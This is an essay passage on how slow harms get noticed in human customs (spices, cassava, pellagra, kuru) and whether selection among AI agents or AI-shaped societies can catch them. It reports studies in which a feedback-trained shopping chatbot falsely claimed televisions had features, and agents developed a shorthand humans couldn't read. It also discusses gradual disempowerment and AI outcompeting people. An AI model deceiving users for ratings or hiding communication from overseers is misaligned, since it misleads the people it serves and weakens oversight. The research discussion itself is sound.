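In ten countries, including India and Thailand, every recipe used at least one spice, while in Norway a third used none. The share of recipes with a spice tended to rise with a country's temperature (the correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hotter countries also made more use of the spices that stopped the most kinds of bacteria, but not significantly more use of the weaker ones. Hot countries had no more kinds of spice plant growing in them than cold ones, so availability doesn't explain the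 pattern.

Billing and Sherman acknowledged that they had inferred the health benefit without measuring it. The laboratory evidence is also hard to apply to cooking, because some tests used the equivalent of 0.1 grams of spice or extract per kilogram and others used 100 grams, which is far more than most cooks would add.

They also tried to deal with Galton's problem by keeping only one country from each group of related cultures, but this left too few countries for useful statistics. They went back to using all 36, citing an argument that shared ancestry is more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one. That argument fails if neighbouring countries share both a climate and a cuisine.

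*Why do hot countries have spicy food?* (Bromham, Skeels and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger study, covering 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines and more than 90 spices. The researchers used methods from evolutionary biology to allow for how closely related the cuisines were and the distance between them. Hot countries did have spicier food, but only as much as one would expect if neighbouring and related cultures cook alike. According to Bromham and Yaxley, distance and relatedness accounted for more than half of the variation in spice use.

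Spice use was still related to foodborne illness, but it was also related to mosquito-borne diseases and fatal car accidents, which no spice can prevent. National income per person predicted spice use better than foodborne illness did, since poorer countries tend to have both spicier food and worse health. Vinegar and alcohol can also kill microbes, but there was no sign that cooks used more of them where infection was a greater risk.

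Hagen and colleagues (2023), in *Homo medicus*, replied that Bromham's team "went too far" in rejecting protection against infection as an explanation. They pointed out that the links with foodborne illness and childhood diarrhoea remained after correcting for ancestry and distance. Food can also carry germs in any climate, for instance from infected animals or human faeces, so temperature may be a poor measure of the danger. They also thought the samples of 36 countries and 70 cuisines were both too small to separate the effects of disease, poverty and climate.

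Bromham and Yaxley accept that the number of spices in a recipe may be the wrong measure, because a lot of chilli could do more than small amounts of several other spices. They still see no convincing support for the hypothesis in these data. Hagen and colleagues are right that the hypothesis remains possible, but the main evidence for it was the pattern with temperature, which now provides little support.

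*No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* (Dujon, Tasiemski and colleagues, 2022) used the same spice data to study a slower harm. It compared spice use in 36 countries with rates of 12 cancers of the mouth, throat and digestive organs. Five of the cancers at first seemed related to spice use, but only pancreatic cancer still did after the study adjusted for alcohol, tobacco and national development. Each extra spice in the average meat recipe was associated with 0.3 to 0.4 fewer cases of pancreatic cancer per 100,000 people. That may be chance, since 12 independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive almost half the time.

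Collecting more recipes is unlikely to settle whether spices prevent illness. If people used more spices where food was more dangerous, countries that use more spices could have at least as much illness as others even if the spices worked. Dujon and colleagues make this point about cancer. A better test would compare households in the same village, weighing the spices they use and recording who falls ill.

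### How slow harms came to an end

The usual explanation for Amazonian cassava, Mexican maize and the Fijian taboos is that customs changed gradually. Its great advantage is that it works even if nobody suspected the harm. But nobody recorded these changes as they happened, so the explanation relies on customs that survived, which are the examples most prone to selection bias.

Outside changes can work much faster. Patrols and missionaries ended the Fore's feasts within about a decade, and the boll weevil reduced pellagra in the Carolinas. But these benefits were luck, and outside changes can also do harm, as the highway to Kinshasa and the new Midwestern mills did. The benefits may not last either, and Southerners lost theirs when cotton recovered.

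Deliberate inquiry was also fast once someone suspected the right cause. Goldberger's diet trials and the Congolese trial of the wetting method each gave good results within about a year. Acting on the answer could take much longer, as with pellagra, where many families couldn't afford a better diet.

Inquiry also depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Pellagra, konzo and kuru attracted investigators because many people in one place had the same unusual symptoms. The extra deaths among children whose parents were cousins never appeared as an outbreak, and researchers needed medical records and statistics to detect them.

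## Do the same conditions hold among AI systems?

An AI system with a false belief about the world will make bad predictions, which training can correct. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs. Capable systems should therefore converge on methods that work. He thinks nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, because a system can do well in every case its developers test and still pursue something harmful elsewhere. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) disagrees, arguing that learning to judge outcomes is probably easy. Its evidence includes the fact that reward models, which score another model's answers during training, are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score.

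Failed predictions and human ratings are both less able to correct an AI system when a harm is slow. If a system recommends a diet that causes nerve damage in ten years, no prediction fails this year, and a person rating the advice today can't see the damage. But if Amazonian cooks got a safe recipe that none of them understood by copying healthier households, selection over a population of AI systems might also correct errors that no single system could detect.

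*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes a general case for selection of this kind. Death and bankruptcy are slow and wasteful signals, but they depend on real results, so they can limit the damage when a faster way of learning is aimed at the wrong thing. They also carry very little information, because a company makes millions of decisions and then either survives or goes bankrupt. Settling a million independent yes-or-no decisions this way would take at least a million of these outcomes, even if luck played no part.

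The essay doubts that human cultures have learned much from such selection, since cultures rarely die out and most customs have little effect on whether a culture survives. Companies do go bankrupt, but a successful one can't copy itself accurately. AI systems don't have that problem, because anyone can copy software exactly.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to using natural selection as a guide to AI training, because developers don't train a model by selecting among many learners that each start from scratch. But selection can still happen after training, when people keep some AI systems and drop others.

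### Fast generations and slow harms

An LLM agent is a large language model set up to work towards a goal in steps, with instructions and often tools and memory. A user can replace one in minutes, so selection could be very fast where results appear quickly. A practice with a 10 percent advantage takes 96 generations to spread. That is 2,400 years for people, but it would be less than two years for agents that users replace every week.

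A harm that takes ten years to appear will take that long however quickly users replace their AI agents, and rapid replacement may make it harder to see. Suppose users replace their agents at random times, after a year on average. Only about one agent in 22,000 would then be at least ten years old, so almost none of the agents a user might copy would have been in use long enough for the harm to appear.

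An AI agent's mistake may also harm someone else. A household that prepared its cassava badly damaged its own health. When an agent gives bad advice, the user falls ill, and other people may keep copying the agent until someone traces the illness to the agent's advice.

Having many copies does help separate a harm from chance. A developer who split a million users evenly between two versions of an agent could detect a rise in the risk of a disease from 1 to about 1.06 percent, far smaller than the doubling in the cassava example. But the developer would still have to follow those users for ten years.

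### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection can change a population of agents that get no feedback. Each run had 20 agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

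Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but it paid one unit for each token it wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable agents at random. The model then wrote a variation of that agent's prompt for a new agent to use.

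A third condition had no money. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of other agents, also chosen at random. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
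| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets, roughly 215 units a round where errors cost money and 209 where tokens did. That was enough to bankrupt it in five rounds. To break even, it had to get 80 percent of its answers right in the first market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

Nobody told the agents how the market paid, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model also lacked this information when it rewrote the prompts. The surviving prompts in the first market contained instructions to be rigorous and work step by step, while those in the second included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". As in Henrich's account of cassava, the population adapted although none of its members could tell what made one variant better than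 another.

But selection favoured only what the market paid for. Models tend to get more sums right when they write out their working, and across all the agents the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Charging for tokens therefore reduced accuracy as well as token use, although nobody intended to reward wrong answers. Similarly, traders in Bandundu paid for dried cassava, but nobody paid for the extra nights of soaking that made it safe.

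Accuracy also seemed to rise without selection, though with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would be a form of cultural attraction. Such a tendency could explain part of the improvement in the first market, but not the collapse in the second, where selection would have had to overcome it.

The experiment is good evidence that selection can work without understanding, but it used one model and one simple task, and it didn't test delayed harm. The agents never learned their results, but the researchers settled accounts after every answer. If the fines had arrived 25 rounds late, no agent in the first market would have gone bankrupt during the run, so selection would never have begun.

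In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), agents that could reason about what they were doing played a game of giving to one another over ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents used advice from the survivors to plan their strategies. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the differences suggest that the same kind of selection can produce different customs in different models. Because the experiment had no condition without selection, some of the change may have come from how new agents wrote their strategies.

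### Copying agents that do well

People can copy a successful agent's prompt or task instructions in seconds. Developers can copy a model's behaviour more broadly by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Either way, they may also copy features that had nothing to do with the success, as the nephew did with his uncle's bow.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated payoff-biased imitation among 512 users. Each user chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The agents then played three games in which selfish behaviour benefits the individual but harms the group, such as harvesting a shared resource that needs time to regrow. Users could find out another user's model, instruction and payoff, but not the strategy the agent followed, so the strategies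 were causally opaque to the users copying them.

Success made only a small difference to whom users copied. A user copied an equally successful peer 50 percent of the time, and a peer who did better by a tenth of the possible range 52.5 percent of the time. The signal was about as weak as in the first row of the copying model, but over 2,000 generations it changed what most users did. If users reconsidered their choices every week, 2,000 generations would take about 38 years.

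The outcome depended on how many agents played together. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents. The average results for the three games were between 4 and 23 percent, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible result for the group) to 100 percent (the best). In groups of four, the averages were between 57 and 91 percent, and in one game most users still had cooperative agents.

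Imitation failed in the large groups because a selfish agent earned more than the cooperative agents around it, even though it made the whole group poorer. Some groups of four happened to contain only cooperative agents, and Willis and colleagues think users could then copy these agents because they did so well. A slow harm that affects all users equally would be just as hard to detect by imitation, because no user would look better off than the rest.

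Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, didn't tell agents what rewards they would get from harvesting a shared resource, so agents had to learn from their own results and from more successful peers. Agents could also punish one another and vote on a common rule. Cooperation could develop with several models, though some were better at it than others. Gupta and colleagues note that rewards in real life are often noisy, delayed or hidden, but in their simulation each agent saw its harvest every round.

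### Customs that outlast an agent

An agent can also learn a custom without learning the reasons for it. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien patient. One agent could see the symptoms, and the other had the list of treatments. When every character they wrote used up scarce time, agents using the stronger models developed a shorthand that people couldn't read.

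The agents invented the shorthand only if they could discuss earlier cases between patients, so it came from planning rather than blind selection. The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer, who saw earlier messages and treatments but not the discussions where the others had agreed on what the terms meant. Newcomers still learned the shorthand, even when they used weaker models that had failed to invent one. A population of agents could in this way keep a harmful practice as easily as a useful one after losing the explanation for it.

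*TerraLingua* (2026) describes agents that need food, live for a limited time, and can leave texts for others to read. Over time the agents divided up work, tried to govern themselves, and produced lineages of texts that built on earlier ones. Such texts could in principle help with delayed harms, because a warning can outlast the agent that wrote it. But some agent would first have to suspect the harm, or at least record evidence that later proved relevant.

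### Variety and change

Copying can only spread a better practice if someone already follows it. Agents with different prompts may still share one underlying model, and if that model has a flaw, comparing the agents won't reveal it. European villages had the same problem with maize, since no household cooked it with alkali. Selection can also reduce variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single one of the original 20.

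Henrich thinks of a society as a collective brain, whose power depends on how many people share ideas and how well connected they are. In their interview, Patel suggested that AI could enlarge this brain enormously, because developers could run huge numbers of agents that exchange knowledge directly. Henrich agreed that the potential was great, though he said he had no strong opinions about it.

He worried that a population of nearly identical agents might have too few of the mistakes and shocks that lead to innovation. Many innovations begin when someone copies incorrectly and gets a better result, or when people who know different things happen to meet. Wars, pandemics and economic crises also force societies to try new things. Earlier work cited in *TerraLingua* gives his worry some support, since it found that groups of language models innovated most when their members were only partly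 connected.

Patel replied that exact copying has advantages. A company that works well today can't reproduce its culture elsewhere or even preserve it, but a company of AI agents could do both and test many variations. Henrich found this interesting but worried that an exact copy might no longer work a decade later, when everything around it had changed. He added that keeping many different versions could solve the problem.

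Copying is also less useful when conditions change quickly, and AI systems' tasks and underlying models can change within months. If a harm took ten years to appear, the agents responsible might have been replaced long before, and their record might be little help in judging their replacements.

### Judging advice after a simulated outcome

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. People usually judge an answer before they have acted on it, so the model may learn to raise their hopes instead of helping them. Their satisfaction is then a misleading early sign, much as fainting was for doctors who bled their patients. Developers may be able to simulate the outcome of an answer instead of waiting for it.

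*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. Another language model played the shopper, who couldn't see all the products' features and had to ask about them. When the simulated shopper judged each conversation straight away, training raised the chatbot's ratings but made the shopper's choices worse. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a feature they lacked.

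The researchers then had a model simulate the result of each purchase before the shopper judged the conversation. A chatbot may gain by exaggerating if that raises the shopper's expectations, but it gains nothing if the simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. This independence removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate.

A study with 200 people compared the two kinds of training. Those who used the conventionally trained chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 after the conversation, but only 2.65 after learning whether the product met their needs. The corresponding ratings for the chatbot trained with simulated hindsight were 3.69 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 percent with the first chatbot and 23 percent with the second. On a scale where buying nothing scored zero and buying an unsuitable product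 scored −1, the first group averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing.

This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the simulation's task was easy because it only involved checking whether a product had a known feature. A simulation based on what Amazonian cooks knew about cassava would have included vomiting but not nerve damage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of cause and effect will need more than a simple query to a model.

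### Using records and understanding causes

Records can also save time. If a harm takes ten years to appear, other people may already have lived through those ten years. Louis's study of bloodletting relied on old hospital cases, and an AI system could search far more than the 77 he used. But records contain only what someone thought to measure, and nobody has ten years of data on an agent released this year.

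AI systems might not have to wait for a harm to appear if they can predict it. A chemist who understands linamarin can measure the cyanide in a loaf on the day someone bakes it, without comparing the health of households. An AI system can use the same chemistry to suggest the same test. Deliberate trials such as Goldberger's were also probably far faster than imitation.

Even so, understanding depends on evidence that may not exist yet. Researchers with modern laboratories still haven't settled how much cyanide from cassava is safe to eat over many years. A better reasoner might see which study to do, but someone would still have to do it, and some studies take years.

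Henrich also doubts that reasoning can foresee everything that selection produces. He argues that one branch of Christianity turned European families into small, monogamous households, which changed how whole societies worked. He wasn't sure an AI would have thought of that.

MIRI argues that humans won't be able to inspect a powerful AI system's plan and tell whether its consequences will be good. If so, people would have to follow steps whose purpose they couldn't see, like Henrich's cook, but without earlier generations having lived with the results.

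Predicting a harm also doesn't ensure that anyone will avoid it. The women of Bandundu soaked their cassava for less time despite a warning about paralysis. An AI agent might likewise recommend something even though it could predict damage in ten years, if its training rewarded it only for how satisfied people were today.

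## Do they hold for societies adjusting to AI?

People are also forming customs about AI, such as customs about whether a small child may have an AI companion or which skills a doctor should keep practising without AI. Some of these customs may prevent slow harms. For example, children who confide mainly in AI companions might find it harder to make friends as adults, though nobody knows whether they do. A parent deciding today is in much the same position as Henrich's cook, because she can see straight away that her child is happy, but any damage would take fifteen years to appear.

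### How long a lesson stays useful

Amazonians had more than 80 generations to learn how to prepare cassava, and the root changed little in that time. AI systems change within months, and the pace is increasing. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

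The pace may rise further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI must be making researchers' own work roughly ten times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and each new improvement is harder to find. An extrapolation that Cotra calls naive leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year if better models keep speeding up research.

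Fast change can make a lesson obsolete before anyone has learned it. Suppose that every five years, on average, AI changes so much that earlier experience with it no longer applies. A lesson that takes ten years to learn would then have about a 14 percent chance of still being useful once learned, or about 2 percent if AI changed twice as fast. If the lesson were about a crop that stays the same for a thousand years on average, the chance would be 99 percent. But daily life may change more slowly than AI models do, and some lessons are more about people than machines. A rule against leaving a child all day with a companion that never disagrees could still be useful after many models have been replaced.

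Rapid change also affects whom people should copy. In his interview with Patel, Henrich said that as cultural change speeds up, people do better to learn from someone younger, because older people developed their skills in a different world. But only older people have lived long enough to show the effects of a slow harm. In the illustrative model of copying, if the share of people old enough to show a practice's benefit fell from 30 to 10 percent, the benefit a learner saw would only equal the visible drawbacks, and the practice would not spread.

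### One world instead of many villages

Societies in a connected world make fewer independent attempts to solve a problem. If each society has a 5 percent chance of finding a safe custom, at least one of 100 separate villages is almost certain to find it, and the others can then copy it. If countries follow one another so closely that they make only three independent attempts, the chance that any of them finds it is 14 percent. Such countries also have fewer comparisons to learn from. For example, some of the Fore's neighbours stopped eating kuru victims, and the difference between north and south later helped to show that they had been right.

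Vallinder reports a sign that countries already act alike. In early 2020, none allowed researchers to test COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. Henrich also worries that variety is being lost, particularly as languages disappear, but he sees new variety too. Japan adopted many Western institutions, yet under similar laws, people there settle disputes by mediation much more often than Americans do.

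Isolation also has a drawback, because a village cut off from its neighbours can't copy their good ideas. Early modern Europe may have had a useful mixture of isolation and contact. Vallinder recounts the historian Joel Mokyr's argument that its scholars shared a language, Latin, and exchanged letters across borders, while its rulers competed with one another. Thinkers persecuted in one state could move to another. For AI, the equivalent would be countries trying different rules and publishing the results.

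Separate trials matter most when a mistake could destroy a whole society, since the people it kills learn nothing from it. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 100 chance each year of destroying any village that follows it. Among 100 such villages, about one disappears each year, and the others can learn from its loss. A single world that follows the same practice has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If it does, its history over those years will look just like that of a world in no danger.

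### Vallinder's case against early lock-in

Vallinder concludes that societies should keep experimenting and avoid lock-in, which means fixing a value or institution so firmly that it can no longer change. In the past, values and institutions changed because rulers died, states competed, new technologies favoured new values, and people rebelled. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in most areas, could remove these sources of change. It wouldn't age, and it could preserve its goals exactly by storing many copies of them. A regime with an automated army wouldn't need soldiers who might join a revolt.

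He worries about lock-in even when it is democratic and well-meant. Humanity gained much of what it has through gradual improvement by trial and error, but a locked-in institution would stop improving and might stop suiting its surroundings. People today find some values of almost every past era horrifying, and their descendants will probably find some of today's horrifying too. Slow harms strengthen his case, because if a custom does its damage after thirty years, a society that makes it permanent after ten will have seen only the benefits.

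Vallinder takes up Henrich's suggestion that societies need variety and a good way of selecting among the alternatives. The philosopher William MacAskill would encourage this through free speech, fairly free migration, and international rules that stop any country from imposing its goals on others. On this view, people should lock in only what prevents worse lock-in and helps them find better arrangements. Vallinder accepts that deliberate design may one day work better than cultural evolution, but warns against assuming too soon that it does.

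One difficulty is that selection between societies has often meant war. Vallinder describes five forms of group competition: violent conflict, differences in survival, migration and birth rates, and the copying of successful groups. Henrich told Patel that governments will probably deteriorate without the threat of conquest. His remedy is to "domesticate" competition, as sport and business do, and he suggested giving each new government department an expiry date. That would force regular reviews, but reviewers would miss a slow harm unless someone had measured it.

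Stuart Armstrong thinks people should be less cautious about change. Democratic market economies regularly discard old customs, and he thinks their record is good enough that nobody should interfere too much. When Patel put this argument to Henrich, Henrich replied that people have often resisted changes that now look good, but that cities also brought epidemics, which foresight might have reduced. Armstrong's argument is reasonable for harms that a society can notice and reverse. It is weaker for harms that nobody survives, because every society with a long record has avoided them so far.

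### When customs no longer need people

Variety helps only if selection favours customs that are good for people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI may weaken this kind of selection. Until now, every custom has needed people to carry it. Recipes and crafts often spread because they helped their users. Other customs exploited human weaknesses, but those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. AI is the first technology that could create ideas, spread them and choose between them without people. A harmful idea might then keep spreading no matter how badly people were doing.

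An early, fairly harmless example comes from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would behave in much the same way after a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

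Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster. AI could test huge numbers of messages to find the ones that best exploit human weaknesses, while people would have less time to develop cultural "antibodies". Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they may face subtler versions of both.

The older cases suggest that competition between groups, the protection AI might remove, was never very effective against slow harms. It hadn't ended the Fore's feasts, for example, when the patrols arrived. The argument that losing this protection would be dangerous is more convincing for extreme harms. People could not have kept up a custom that killed everyone who followed it, but machines might be able to keep spreading such a custom.

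*Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that economies and governments have had to serve people partly because they needed people's work and taxes. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* agrees that culture will lose an old constraint but doubts that all of humanity would lose control. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, people will still own most of the wealth and so will decide which culture sells. It also expects that people whom AI exploits will "be visibly doing quite badly" and lose status, while others copy those who flourish.

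This is payoff-biased imitation again, with the same weakness against slow harms. People can learn from a friend who loses his job because he spends all night talking to a chatbot, but they can't yet learn from harm that will take fifteen years to appear. The same post argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, with help from truthful AI. That is a better answer because it doesn't depend on neighbours noticing who is ill, but someone still has to detect the problem while people have the power to act.

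Others question whether losing power would be so bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett points out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, who still needed farms, doctors and clean water. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that an AI that neither needed people nor cared about them could outbid them for land and energy. Laws might protect people, but only while the AI stood to lose a lot by breaking them, relative to what it could produce, or while someone stronger than the AI enforced them.

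### Studies, incident reports and audits

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would reduce it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, sometimes before a technology arrives. Modern societies also have methods for finding slow harms, such as Goldberger's diet trials and the Bradford study of cousins' children.

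Such methods can detect more the longer they run. The table gives the share of eventual cases that would appear during each of three observation periods if a hidden harm were equally likely to appear in any month.

| Average delay | Three months | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | more than 99% | 100% | 100% |
| One year | 22% | 63% | more than 99% |
| Ten years | 2% | 10% | 63% |
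| Thirty years | 1% | 3% | 28% |

In a staged release, a company offers a product to a small group before everyone else. A wait of three months between the two corresponds to the first column. Suppose 10,000 people try a new AI companion early and it eventually harms 1 in 100 of them. If the harm takes ten years on average to appear, two or three of those 100 cases would show up before the general release, and nobody could tell them apart from ordinary misfortune. Harms with a delay like kuru's are even harder to catch this way, because almost no cases appear in the first few years.

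Long studies of AI users can't yet fill the gap. Chatbots based on large language models came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so as of December 2026 nobody can have followed their users for much more than four years. Researchers can look for early signs, as the wetting trial did when it measured thiocyanate in children's urine. For example, they could test every six months how well doctors diagnose patients without AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It doesn't treat all deference to AI as a problem, and it identifies a potential for harm rather than harm that has already happened.

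Incident reports work best for sudden harms with an obvious cause. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert could spread news of a dangerous failure within days, but alerts would miss a small rise in loneliness over twenty years because it would never count as an incident.

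Outside audits can find warning signs before any harm occurs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR private data for the review. The public could check much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Audits can assess what a model can do now, but they can't observe how ten years of using it will affect people.

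Governments may also ignore a slow harm after someone has found it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that decision makers focus on conspicuous minor problems and neglect serious ones that attract less attention. It adds that institutions which treat human judgement as a source of delay will keep bypassing it, until people no longer have the expertise or standing to challenge an AI's decisions. Researchers who took twenty years to find a harm might then report it to officials who could no longer do much about it.
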